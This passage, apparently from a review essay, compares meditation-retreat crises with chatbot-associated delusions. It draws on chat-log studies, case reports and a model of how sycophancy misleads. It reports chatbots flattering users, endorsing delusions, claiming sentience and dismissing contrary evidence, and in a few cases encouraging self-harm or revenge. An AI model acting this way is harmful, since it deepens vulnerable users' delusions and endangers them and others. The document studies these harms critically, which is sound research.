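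Meditators commonly see distress as progress because they believe in purification, the idea that distress is a sign of something bad leaving the mind. Palitsky, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Relationships between Religious and Scientific Worldviews in the Narratives of Western Buddhists*, found that VCE interviewees explained purification in both religious and scientific terms. One Tibetan Buddhist teacher compared purifying karmic patterns to "undoing those grooves in your brain". The neuroscience makes the idea sound more credible, but it doesn't help the student judge when to stop.

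Students may also have social reasons to prefer this explanation. Getting through a crisis without outside help can raise a person's standing in a meditation community, and some practitioners felt that taking medication had lowered theirs.

Calling a meditator's experience an illness can get them treated, but fear of that label can keep them silent. One Tibetan Buddhist practitioner had intense and disturbing visions of demons while living in a place where other people made the medical decisions. The practitioner expected to be "pumped full of Thorazine", an antipsychotic, if anyone found out about the visions, and so told nobody.

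Palitsky and colleagues analysed interviews with 68 practitioners and 33 experts and described five ways in which people related religion to science. Some thought the two conflicted and chose between them. Others thought they were compatible. Some treated one as more fundamental and fitted the other within it. Others gave each its own domain, and some thought each improved the other.

Two practitioners who saw a conflict resolved it in opposite ways. One, a man on a Zen retreat, thought he had regained access to a higher wisdom, but soon had hallucinations and fantasies of being a "world-savior". He had to leave and received psychiatric treatment. Later he read research on how the brain constructs experiences to fit existing beliefs, and concluded that his earlier worldview had been an illusion.

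The other practitioner had such severe changes in perception after a retreat that she had trouble walking down the street. Her psychiatrist told her to stop meditating, but she was sure meditation would also be the way out. Her symptoms continued on and off for nearly a decade. She regards her eventual improvement as proof that she was right, though she might have recovered sooner if she had stopped.

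The other views make it easier to accept help without giving up a religious belief. One Zen teacher tells students that Zen won't cure their emotional problems and that they should see a therapist. The teacher can refer someone without deciding whether their vision was genuine. A student who puts religion first may accept medication but refuse to stop meditating, because stopping would mean abandoning the goal of practice. That is a reason to ask students which kinds of help they would refuse, and why. Palitsky and colleagues didn't test whether people with any of these views recovered better.

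If a student believes he is a messiah, a teacher who calls his experience "progress" could confirm the belief, and one who calls it "illness" could seem part of a plot against him. A more careful teacher could say that meditators do sometimes have such experiences, that they can feel completely real, and that the student needs to sleep and see a doctor before deciding what they mean. No study has tested this wording, but there is some reason to think that students can wait to interpret their experiences. Wood and colleagues interviewed 13 people about intense experiences in meditation, and for most of them the meaning became clear only through later conversations with others.

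### Family and clinicians

When a student has lost the critical attitude, it is often relatives who seek help. Britton says she hears of one or two cases of mania, delusion-like beliefs or psychosis each month, usually from parents, who often call from a hospital. The young man saw therapists because his parents insisted. The Eastern European woman's boyfriend suggested during the retreat that she stop, but her teacher had already told her to go on. A retreat centre could involve relatives earlier if it kept a relative's phone number and was willing to call.

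In an older interview study that Lindahl and colleagues cite, meditation teachers whose training included psychology were more likely than other teachers to consult mental health professionals about severe problems. They also thought that pushing fragile students to "break through" could damage them. Practitioners in the VCE project found therapists more helpful when the therapists understood their beliefs. One practitioner wanted retreats to have experienced staff and provide a list of local psychiatrists and psychologists familiar with meditation.

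Lindahl and colleagues recommend a "person-centred" approach, in which the helper works with the student's own values and goals. Britton suggests asking, "What would be helpful for you right now?" The question suits a student who is frightened and wants help. But the young man might have answered that he needed to sit under a tree and suffer, so a teacher couldn't have relied on his answer alone.

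### Should an episode run its course?

Teachers and clinicians disagree most about medication. The psychologist and Vipassana teacher Jack Kornfield wrote in 1979 that strong fear and insecurity in meditation "are usually resolved by surrender", meaning experiencing them fully. He considered hallucinations and other unusual experiences normal among practised students. On this view, a psychiatrist who suppresses such experiences with medication may interrupt something valuable and leave the student with a stigma.

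Some evidence supports waiting. About 5% of people have psychotic symptoms at some time, but fewer than 1% receive a diagnosis of schizophrenia, so many episodes don't lead to a lasting illness. Brief psychotic disorder, by definition, lasts less than a month. The young man recovered without medication, though it took six months.

Those who favor medical treatment can point to the harm of leaving a serious illness untreated. Lindahl and colleagues found that medication often helped practitioners become stable and function again. They also conclude that there is evidence of poor outcomes when people don't follow a biomedical approach, but no corresponding evidence of good outcomes when people follow an approach that treats the experience as normal. *I was trying to save the world* adds that brief but recurrent psychotic states can develop into more serious disorders if untreated. The woman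 from the Tibetan retreat became stable in her second episode after a doctor gave her an antipsychotic.

No trial has randomly assigned people in a meditation crisis to medication or to waiting with support. The studies of untreated illness that Lindahl and colleagues cite are about psychiatric patients in general, so the results may not apply to every meditator with a strange belief. The non-medical approach may lack evidence only because few researchers have studied it. Individual recoveries can't show which approach works better, because some people who improved on medication would have improved without it, and those who did worst without it may be missing from the interviews.

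Even so, missing the start of mania or a lasting psychosis can do far more damage than an unnecessary psychiatric assessment. An assessment doesn't commit anyone to taking drugs, and the psychiatrist can decide to wait while relatives keep watch. The case for a prompt assessment is therefore much stronger than the case for medicating every student with a delusion-like belief. The student can also stop meditating during the wait, although teachers who recommend "surrender" often treat waiting and continuing to meditate as the same thing.

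### After the retreat

Leaving a retreat can relieve some problems and expose others. In the VCE project, 88% of practitioners said their difficulties had carried over into life outside formal practice, and the median duration was between one and three years. For some, a heightened sensitivity to sound or light that had been no trouble on retreat became a problem at work or with their families.

The Eastern European woman's paranoia grew on the journey home. A call from the retreat in the first few days and another within the month might have caught both of her episodes. The Zen centre required a psychiatrist's note from the student with bipolar disorder, which may have protected the centre but left him to find help alone while he was manic.

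Cheetah House tries to provide this missing help. After the VCE project published its first paper in 2017, hundreds of distressed meditators called the laboratory at Brown University. Britton spoke to about the first 500 and then founded Cheetah House to take over the work. It now offers individual consultations, support groups and online courses, and advises teachers and clinicians on particular cases.

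The ten people on its Care Team have all recovered from a meditation crisis. They train in listening, setting boundaries and gently questioning a person's assumptions. Most callers are anxious, panicky or unable to sleep, and can no longer meditate. They have often heard that such problems are extremely rare, and Britton says talking to someone who has had them too is a huge relief. The organisation doesn't try to settle whether an experience was spiritual progress, a debate Britton calls a "red herring" when a person is in trouble.

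This approach makes sense for people who feel isolated and ashamed. It is less clear how well it works for someone with a delusional belief, who may not think anything is wrong. Britton gives no figures on how many callers recover, and none of the recent papers on Cheetah House's reading list appears to evaluate its services. An independent evaluation would be particularly useful because the same person founded the service and leads much of the research behind it.

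### Screening and training

Religion Dispatches' *Meditation Sickness* reports that meditation centres also try to prevent crises, and continue to rework how they screen applicants. Screening can identify someone with bipolar disorder who has just stopped taking lithium, but it would have missed the young man and the Eastern European woman, because neither had a psychiatric history. A strict rule may also encourage applicants to hide their history, and then the teacher won't know about it if something goes wrong.

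Training teachers could help students whom screening misses. Tricycle reported that in April 2018, Britton, Jared Lindahl and the trauma specialist David Treleaven began a three-day programme called First Do No Harm for meditation teachers and people who run mindfulness courses. Some meditation centres now use Cheetah House's online courses to train their staff.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to mindfulness courses. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* reports that none of the 60 original VCE practitioners had taken an evidence-based mindfulness programme. But some of them had problems while meditating for less than an hour a day, or within their first 50 hours of practice, so a course leader can't assume that only long retreats cause harm.

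No published trial shows that screening or teacher training reduces the number or length of crises. Britton's team is now studying 800 people in several countries to learn how other people's responses affect a meditator in difficulty. The study should give better evidence on which responses are associated with recovery, but only a trial could show that training teachers to respond differently improves recovery.

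## What happens in conversations where a chatbot reinforces delusions?

Unlike a crisis on a retreat, a conversation with a chatbot leaves a written record, so researchers can read what both sides wrote as a false belief grew. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had a sycophantic update withdrawn in April 2025.

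The team, led from Stanford University, recruited some participants through a survey and others through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. It excluded logs that didn't appear to show delusions. Like the VCE interviews, the study can therefore describe such episodes but can't show how common they are. It also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so some of what it found may be just as common in their chats.

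### What the logs contain

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as romantic interest or a claim to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model then scored how well every message matched each code, taking into account the three messages before it. To check the results, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, and their majority judgment matched the model's 78% of the time.

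The model's errors mostly inflated the counts. In the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, the model found 49 matches, while the majority vote of the human reviewers found 25. Some codes were much more reliable than others.

| What the message contained | Sender | Share of the sender's messages | Flagged messages that the human majority accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or encouragement | Chatbot | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
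| Talk of awakening, consciousness or similar themes | Chatbot | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| A claim that the user or the chat had grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| A summary of what the user had just written | Chatbot | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Support for an implausible belief | Chatbot | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| A claim or hint that the chatbot was sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Delusional thinking | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

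These percentages are averages of each participant's own rate. Otherwise one person, who accounts for 31% of all the messages, would have dominated them.

The finding that chatbots often presented themselves as sentient is among the most reliable. The figure for how often they made claims of grand significance is much less reliable, although there are striking examples, such as a reply predicting that the user would be interviewed, "monitored (a little)" and eventually "heavily recruited". Moore and colleagues often saw chatbots rephrase a user's idea, extend it, and then describe it as unique and important.

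The research reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures include summaries and encouragement, which a good therapist also offers, so they are less damning than they sound. It is more worrying that chatbots supported implausible beliefs at nearly twice the rate at which users expressed delusional thinking, though chatbot replies tend to be long and so have more room for such statements.

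Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that AI is sentient. Many of these conversations began with ordinary topics. One user first asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another, after discussing physics, came to believe in a method for seeing the future and decided to notify space agencies.

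Chatbots dismissed contrary evidence in under 3% of their messages, but these dismissals could matter a great deal. One user brought in articles and other people's accounts that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

### Affection and long conversations

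All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person and expressed friendship towards it, and 15 expressed romantic interest in at least five messages. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient, compared with the average across all the logs. When a chatbot is playing a user's lover, both will send many such messages, so these ratios would be high even if no single message from the user changed the chatbot's behavior.

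Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point, such as halfway through. They suspect that romantic messages keep people talking, but their method can't show this. Halfway through a 1,000-message conversation, 500 messages remain, compared with ten in a 20-message conversation. The comparison therefore mainly shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations, which may also be because affection develops as people keep talking.

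### Suicidal and violent thoughts

Users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their pain in 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56%. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Another 82 messages expressed a wish to hurt other people, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of these cases. Moore and colleagues mostly report that it encouraged violence in a third of them, but one passage gives 17%. Even the lower figure may be too high, because when people checked ten messages that the model had flagged as encouraging violence, the majority agreed on only three. These percentages also come from very few people, since only three users wrote five or more suicidal messages and only two wrote five or more violent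 ones.

In at least one exchange, a user who thought an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

### The 185 reports

Chat logs show little of what happened in the rest of a user's life. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project collected between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. The chat-log study drew on the same support group, so some people may appear in both.

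Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47 reports), followed by religion (18). Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why grandiose beliefs were more common. This is plausible, since flattery gives people a reason to think they are exceptional, but people who already think so may also be the most likely to enjoy a flattering chatbot. The researchers also had no comparison group of people whose delusions were unrelated to AI.

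The raters found that a chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 cases. The true share could be much higher, because the raters saw only short accounts and could count validation only if someone had mentioned it. In the chat logs, each of the 19 users received at least five messages supporting an implausible belief.

Social isolation appears in 57% of all the reports, including about 84% of those written by other people but only 31% of those written by users. The form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others, and they may also notice a withdrawal that the user doesn't. It is also unclear whether the isolation or the chatbot use came first. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, so some people were probably already lonely.

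Only 16% of the reports mention lost sleep. The form for relatives and friends had no question about it, so the true share could be much higher.

### A student and a doctor's night on call

There are fewer case reports, but they include a medical examination. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use in the student who believed he could protect Europe from American tariffs. He entered the ward voluntarily, but staff then gave him benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, against his will. His mania and delusions faded gradually after he left. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions.

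It is unclear whether his growing use of ChatGPT came before his mania. People who are becoming manic tend to do more of everything, so this could have been an early symptom, just as a sudden enthusiasm for meditation can be. Comparing the dates of his messages with the first signs of mania might help to show which came first.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, Ms. A, who had several risk factors. She was taking a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, had a history of depression and anxiety, and had a "36-hour sleep deficit" after being on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She began asking GPT-4o whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was supposed to find.

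The chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But she spent another sleepless night giving it more details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". It listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, it reassured her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

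Ms. A had worked with language models and understood how they function, though she had never used a chatbot. Neither this knowledge nor the chatbot's accurate warning protected her, perhaps because she could keep asking until the replies became more encouraging.

She recovered within a week on an antipsychotic and a sedative for sleep. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT, which had moved to GPT-5. She found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother.

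She relapsed after resuming chatbot use, as some meditators do after resuming meditation, but her medication had also changed, and she had lost sleep before both episodes. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't imply that the chatbot was the cause.

### Patients at one medical centre

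In October 2026, Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* that 61% of patients with AI psychosis at one medical centre were having their first psychotic episode. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers searched patients' records for words such as "ChatGPT" and kept the patients whose main diagnosis involved psychosis. Three raters then read the notes.

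Of the 73 relevant patients, the raters linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and the remaining 17 had used chatbots with no clear effect either way. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that 17 of the 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use (61%) were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI.

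The raters classified the chatbot's role using the four that Harvard's John Torous and his co-authors distinguish. In 64% of cases, they judged that it had amplified existing symptoms, and they rarely judged it a catalyst. These results suggest that the 61% does not mean chatbots are making healthy people psychotic. People can have strange experiences for some time before a first episode brings them to a doctor. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, says that such people are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot can then supply the appraisal, much as a meditation teacher does for a frightened student.

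The 28 patients were 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at the centre during the study. This is probably an undercount, because the search found chatbot use only where a clinician had recorded it. The percentage also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, since many of those users would be ill for reasons other than chatbot use.

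Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this timing with the model's sycophancy. But more than half of the study period also came after the release, and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout.

Other clinicians have found similar patients. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatric case notes that identified 38 people whom a chatbot may have harmed. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of patient records that found cases of worsening eating disorders and encouragement of self-harm, as well as delusions. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that a forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people accused of violent felonies in one year, and that two of them had messianic beliefs that had intensified with chatbot use before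 the crimes.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only gullible or ill people can be drawn into these spirals. An ideal Bayesian changes their confidence in a belief by exactly as much as each new piece of evidence justifies, given what they assume about its source.

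Suppose a woman has a formula for predicting share prices. It doesn't work, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. Each day there are two new test results, and each has a 40% chance of looking favourable by luck. If the formula worked, each would have a 60% chance. (Chandra and colleagues used these probabilities in an example about vaccine safety.) Every day she asks a chatbot about the formula, and it tells her one of the two results.

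A favourable result is 1.5 times as likely if the formula works as if it doesn't (60% divided by 40%), so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5. One favourable result raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Twelve in a row would take it past 99%. An unfavourable result divides the odds by 1.5.

What happens next depends on how the chatbot picks the result. If it is impartial, it picks one of the two at random, and she hears good news on 40% of days. A sycophantic chatbot that can only tell the truth picks a favourable result whenever there is one. Both results are unfavourable on 36% of days (0.6 × 0.6), so it can find good news on the other 64%. A sycophantic chatbot that can also make things up has good news every day. If she sounds hopeful every time she asks, a typical run of 25 days would look like this:

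| Chatbot | Favourable results | Unfavourable results | Her confidence that the formula works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 10 | 15 | 12% |
| Sycophantic but truthful | 16 | 9 | 94% |
| Sycophantic and free to invent | 25 | 0 | over 99.9% |

Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot picks results at random. The truthful chatbot tells her nothing false, but it leaves out the results that would have corrected her.

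Truthfulness still helps, for two reasons. First, when both results are bad, a truthful chatbot has to give her bad news. Second, in the full model she voices hope or doubt according to her current confidence. When she voices doubt, a sycophantic chatbot tries to confirm it, and it can find an unfavourable result on 84% of days, so it can truthfully confirm her doubts more often than her hopes. But an early run of good news can make her more hopeful, which leads the chatbot to select more good news.

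Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could make things up, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a false claim. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the share of users who became this certain, but that share still rose with sycophancy, and the increase was detectable even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

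Chandra and colleagues also tried warning the user, so that she knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much from its replies. This also helped, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot could still mislead her, while she could detect an extremely sycophantic one. Selected truths were more dangerous to a warned user than inventions, probably because the selection is harder to notice. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose cases the paper describes, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

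The simulated user begins undecided and hears from nobody except the chatbot. Most people would start out nearly certain that they had not found a way to save Europe, but someone who gave the idea one chance in a thousand and kept asking hopefully would need only 29 favourable replies in a row to pass 99%, compared with 12 for the undecided user. The more serious limitation is that the simulated user would change her mind given enough contrary evidence, whereas a delusion by definition resists it. The model can explain how someone becomes confident of a false belief, but not why the belief then becomes fixed or why someone stops sleeping.

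### When the chatbot's replies change too

The chatbot in Chandra's model follows the same rule throughout, whereas real chatbots adapt to the conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that user and chatbot can therefore amplify each other's delusional statements. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. When a user expresses suspicion, it becomes part of the text that the model continues, and the reply becomes more suspicious. The user then treats the reply as independent confirmation.

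Researchers tested whether a user and a chatbot can increase each other's paranoia by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. Over 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbot copies to reinforce paranoia. The experiment shows that this feedback loop can occur between two models, but not how strongly it affects people.

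*New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) describes a related explanation from psychiatrists at King's College London and a German university. They propose that chatbots create an "amplification spiral" by copying the user's way of speaking, tailoring replies to the person, and avoiding contradiction. A reply in the user's vocabulary can make the user feel understood, which makes the agreement more persuasive.

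Leaving a bad conversation can usually interrupt it, but the beliefs in the Stanford logs lasted for months and across hundreds of chats, even though half of the conversations had no more than about 14 messages. Users deliberately carried some of these beliefs into new chats. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another and kept refining it. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Another user began with a special greeting to check that it was still the same chatbot.

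Automatic memory can have the same effect without any effort from the user. OpenAI introduced memory across chats in April 2025, the same month as the sycophantic update. In most of the 86 dated reports in Morrin's study, the harm began between that April and September. Either change could explain this timing, so it can't show which mattered more, and neither may have been decisive. Recall may also have affected the pattern, because the survey opened in August 2025, when events from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds. Nobody has yet compared similar users with memory switched on and off.

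The chatbot's character can also change. A language model can write in almost any voice, but its developers train it to write as a helpful assistant by default. "Persona drift" is a gradual move away from this character. In *Spiralware*, an essay on spiritual uses of AI, the psychiatrist Tom Pollak argues that conversations about existence are particularly likely to cause this drift. He bases this on clinical experience, users' accounts and research by Anthropic into how models work internally.

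The chat logs are consistent with this view, but there may be a simpler cause, which is that several users asked the chatbot to take on a new character. One had it play a prophet and help write mystical texts, and eventually identified it as one of the beings in them. Another had it play a character from a screenplay and fell in love with the character after receiving love letters. In these cases the chatbot was following instructions, at least at first, and the danger came when the user stopped treating the character as fiction.

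### Spiral personas

In the spring and summer of 2025, many users described chatbots that seemed to wake up mid-conversation and take a name. According to Pollak, one of Morrin's co-authors, these characters wrote about recursion and resonance, used imagery of lattices, mirrors and flames, and encouraged their users to spread the word. The writer Adele Lopez named them "spiral personas" because they kept returning to the image of a spiral. *Rolling Stone* later used "spiralism" for the loose religious movement that formed around them.

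Strangers' chatbots converge on the same imagery partly because users have shared symbols and "seed prompts", ready-made messages for producing such a character. The models also appear to contribute. Pollak notes that when two models converse without a human, they can drift into similar talk, a tendency known as the "spiritual bliss attractor".

In the Stanford logs, much of this language also seems to have come from the chatbots. Awakening, consciousness and related themes appeared in 42% of chatbot messages and 19% of users' messages. The researchers' category was broad enough to include a sober question about whether AI is conscious, so the figures don't measure spiralism itself. Still, a user whose chatbot raises these themes unprompted could easily take them as a discovery, and then find strangers online whose chatbots had apparently made the same discovery.

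Most people who have such conversations probably don't become psychotic. Lopez thought many of the cases she studied were harmless, and Pollak thinks some people gain something valuable from these conversations. He sees delusions as the extreme end of a much wider range of experiences that people find meaningful. His evidence is informal, because nobody has followed a representative group of these users.

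Companies now sell what Pollak calls "spiralware", products designed to produce experiences of this kind. One app, Oversoul, certifies its users' spiritual attainment by promoting them through ranks from Seeker to Awakened. Pollak found no sign of structured human oversight in the app.

Pollak is most concerned about apps that speak as the user's "higher self". Advice that seems to come from a wiser version of oneself is harder to reject than a guru's advice, which people can dismiss as someone else's opinion. He suspects that regulators and safety-test designers will overlook these apps, and he wants researchers to test them alongside general-purpose chatbots.

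## How far do findings about meditators apply to chatbot users?

James, the man who bought a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, had no psychiatric history. Over twelve weeks of conversation, he came to believe that he was on a "mission to save the world", according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. The young man on his fourth meditation retreat believed that he had to sacrifice himself to save mankind. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because grandiose delusions are among the most common kinds of delusion in all cultures. Two people can come to the same belief in different ways, so a useful comparison has to look at the conditions in which the belief developed.

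### Conditions the two groups share

Some chatbot users create conditions at home much like those of a retreat. In *The City of AI Djinns* (2026), Jules Evans, a writer on ecstatic experiences, describes Paul, a 52-year-old British psychiatrist. Paul lived alone, had nobody nearby to talk to about mysticism, and was using AI to write two or three 5,000-word patient assessments a day. He began talking to chatbots for up to 20 hours a day. One night he spent ten hours with ChatGPT, which gave itself a Sanskrit name. He thought of himself as Dionysus and the chatbot as Persephone, and it "didn't push back". Around that time he stopped taking his medication for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and then spent several weeks in what Evans calls a mystical-psychotic state.

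In the table, "shown" means that someone has documented the feature in people who developed such beliefs, not that the feature caused the beliefs.

| Feature | Meditators | Chatbot users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours | A shopkeeper became manic after a course with 11 hours of meditation a day. | Paul talked to chatbots for up to 20 hours a day. | Shown in both |
| Lost sleep | A man who became psychotic on a 20-day retreat was sleeping four or five hours a night. | Ms. A had lost a night's sleep on call and stayed up another night with ChatGPT. | Shown in both |
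| Isolation | Many retreats require silence. | More than half of the 185 reports of harm mention isolation. | Shown in both |
| A trusted authority that interprets the experience | A teacher told a frightened woman to keep meditating, and she did. | Chatbots offer interpretations, but it is unclear how far users defer to them. | Shown in meditators, supposed in chatbot users |
| A story of special progress | Some students take strange experiences as stages of insight. | Some users believe that they have awakened an AI. | Shown in both |
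| Loss of doubt | The young man stopped recognising his visions as mental images. | Ms. A became convinced that she could reach her dead brother. | Shown in both |

No study has shown that any of these features causes delusional beliefs in either group. In *I was trying to save the world*, meditators with such beliefs did not differ significantly from the others in whether they practised on retreat or at home, or whether they had a teacher or a meditation community. The comparison was small and included only meditators who had had difficulties of some kind. Nobody has made a similar comparison for chatbot users. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Echo Chamber of One* that there are no figures on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm.

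The importance of lost sleep probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on what the person was doing while awake. Isolation is harder to compare, because a chatbot always replies, while hardly anyone does on a silent retreat. Au Yeung and colleagues use the term "redirected sociality" to describe how some users withdraw from other people but are intensely sociable with the chatbot. A meditation teacher's advice to seek company might therefore mean little to a user who feels he already has it.

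The evidence on authority is weaker for chatbot users. Au Yeung and colleagues list deference, in which users hand over decisions and moral judgments to the chatbot, among the patterns in reported cases, but they say this item reflects their own clinical framing. Pierre and colleagues suggest that treating a chatbot as godlike may be a red flag, but they base this largely on one patient. Users may not need to trust a chatbot much to keep talking to it. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both suspected their chatbots of flattery and kept talking to them.

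Meditators usually understand their progress through a story that their tradition already had. Other students have heard it, teachers can say where a particular experience fits, and the tradition includes warnings about false attainment. A chatbot, by contrast, can make up a story for a single user. Evans (2025), in *What AI harm reduction can learn from psychedelic integration*, describes a common pattern in which the chatbot agrees that it is conscious, calls this a turning point in spiritual evolution and tells the user that they played a unique part in it.

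Meditators and chatbot users seem alike in losing their doubt partly because of how the cases were chosen. Researchers and doctors wrote up many of these people because they had delusions, and delusions involve a loss of doubt whatever their cause.

### Where the two situations differ

Meditation can change perception before anyone offers an interpretation. Retreats reduce sensory input, and sensory deprivation is known to produce hallucinations, distorted perception and delusions, which leave the meditator with a strange experience to explain. For many chatbot users, the explanation seems to come first. Au Yeung and colleagues found few reports of hallucinations, and in some of those the user was reading a "voice" or an intention into text on the screen. *Playing with the dials of belief* treats a chatbot's replies as testimony, which users weigh much as they would a witness's statement.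 Settings such as memory and the chatbot's manner towards the user affect how much weight the replies are given.

This difference isn't absolute, because words can also change what people perceive. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studies believers who read and meditate on a text for hours until its words and images appear in their dreams, bodily sensations and everyday coincidences. They then take these experiences as proof that the text is true. Evans expects the process to be faster and more intense when the text is endless, responds to what the reader writes and includes the reader's name. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

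A chatbot is also always available, whereas a retreat ends. Pollak (2026) writes that people once waited for months in an ashram to catch sight of their guru but will soon be able to spend 24 hours a day with one. After a retreat, people return to ordinary sleep and company, and their relatives have a chance to notice that something is wrong. But the contrast is easy to exaggerate, because most of the delusion-like beliefs in the VCE interviews continued outside formal practice, and meditating at home has no set end date either.

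Unlike a chatbot, a teacher can see that a student is restless or has stopped eating. In his essay on spiralware, Pollak worries about an endlessly affirming guide "with no body, no duty of care". But a chatbot may receive evidence that a teacher never gets. No teacher knew of the young man's theory that the retreat was a set-up until he marched into the hall, whereas someone with a similar theory might well type it out for a chatbot on the first evening.

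Finally, meditators chose a practice known to alter the mind, and a retreat centre can question and warn them beforehand. The student in Østergaard's case report wanted help with his thesis, and most reported cases began with similarly ordinary use. Such users have no reason to expect a strange experience and no teaching to prepare them for one. People who pay for an app that promises awakening are an exception. Choosing to meditate also makes meditators an unusual group, so what is typical of them may not be typical of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots.

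### Delusions as a social problem

Psychologists have usually explained delusions as a fault in reasoning. *Derationalizing Delusions* (Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the known faults are too small to explain them. In one common test, people draw beads until they feel ready to say which of two jars the beads come from. People with delusions draw only 0.6 fewer beads on average before deciding, and 40% to 50% of patients don't decide early at all.

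Bell and colleagues think the content of delusions is a better clue. Most delusions are about other people, such as who is plotting against the believer or secretly in love with them. Grandiose delusions are typically about the believer's own rank or mission to others. Bell and colleagues therefore propose that delusions involve a fault in "coalitional cognition", the abilities people use to form alliances, judge status and adjust their beliefs to those of a group.

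Healthy people can also acquire very strange beliefs from those around them. Bell and colleagues describe small religious groups whose members have intense contact with one another and few outside ties. One group expected a nuclear war to kill a third of the world's population, after which its members would receive miraculous healing powers and save humanity. Social isolation and a close, dependent relationship also make *folie à deux* more likely. A retreat can provide the isolation, and heavy chatbot use can provide both. People also seem to readily treat a chatbot as a social partner. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in ten countries in which 68% rated GPT-4o as human-like.

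Beliefs that healthy people absorb from a group tend to fade when the group changes or loses interest, whereas a delusion persists even when the people around the believer challenge it. A chatbot user who has merely absorbed a belief should begin to doubt it once the chatbot stops agreeing and friends get involved, but a more sceptical chatbot may do very little for a user with a true delusion. Both kinds of user probably exist, just as some meditators dropped their beliefs when the retreat ended and others needed medication.

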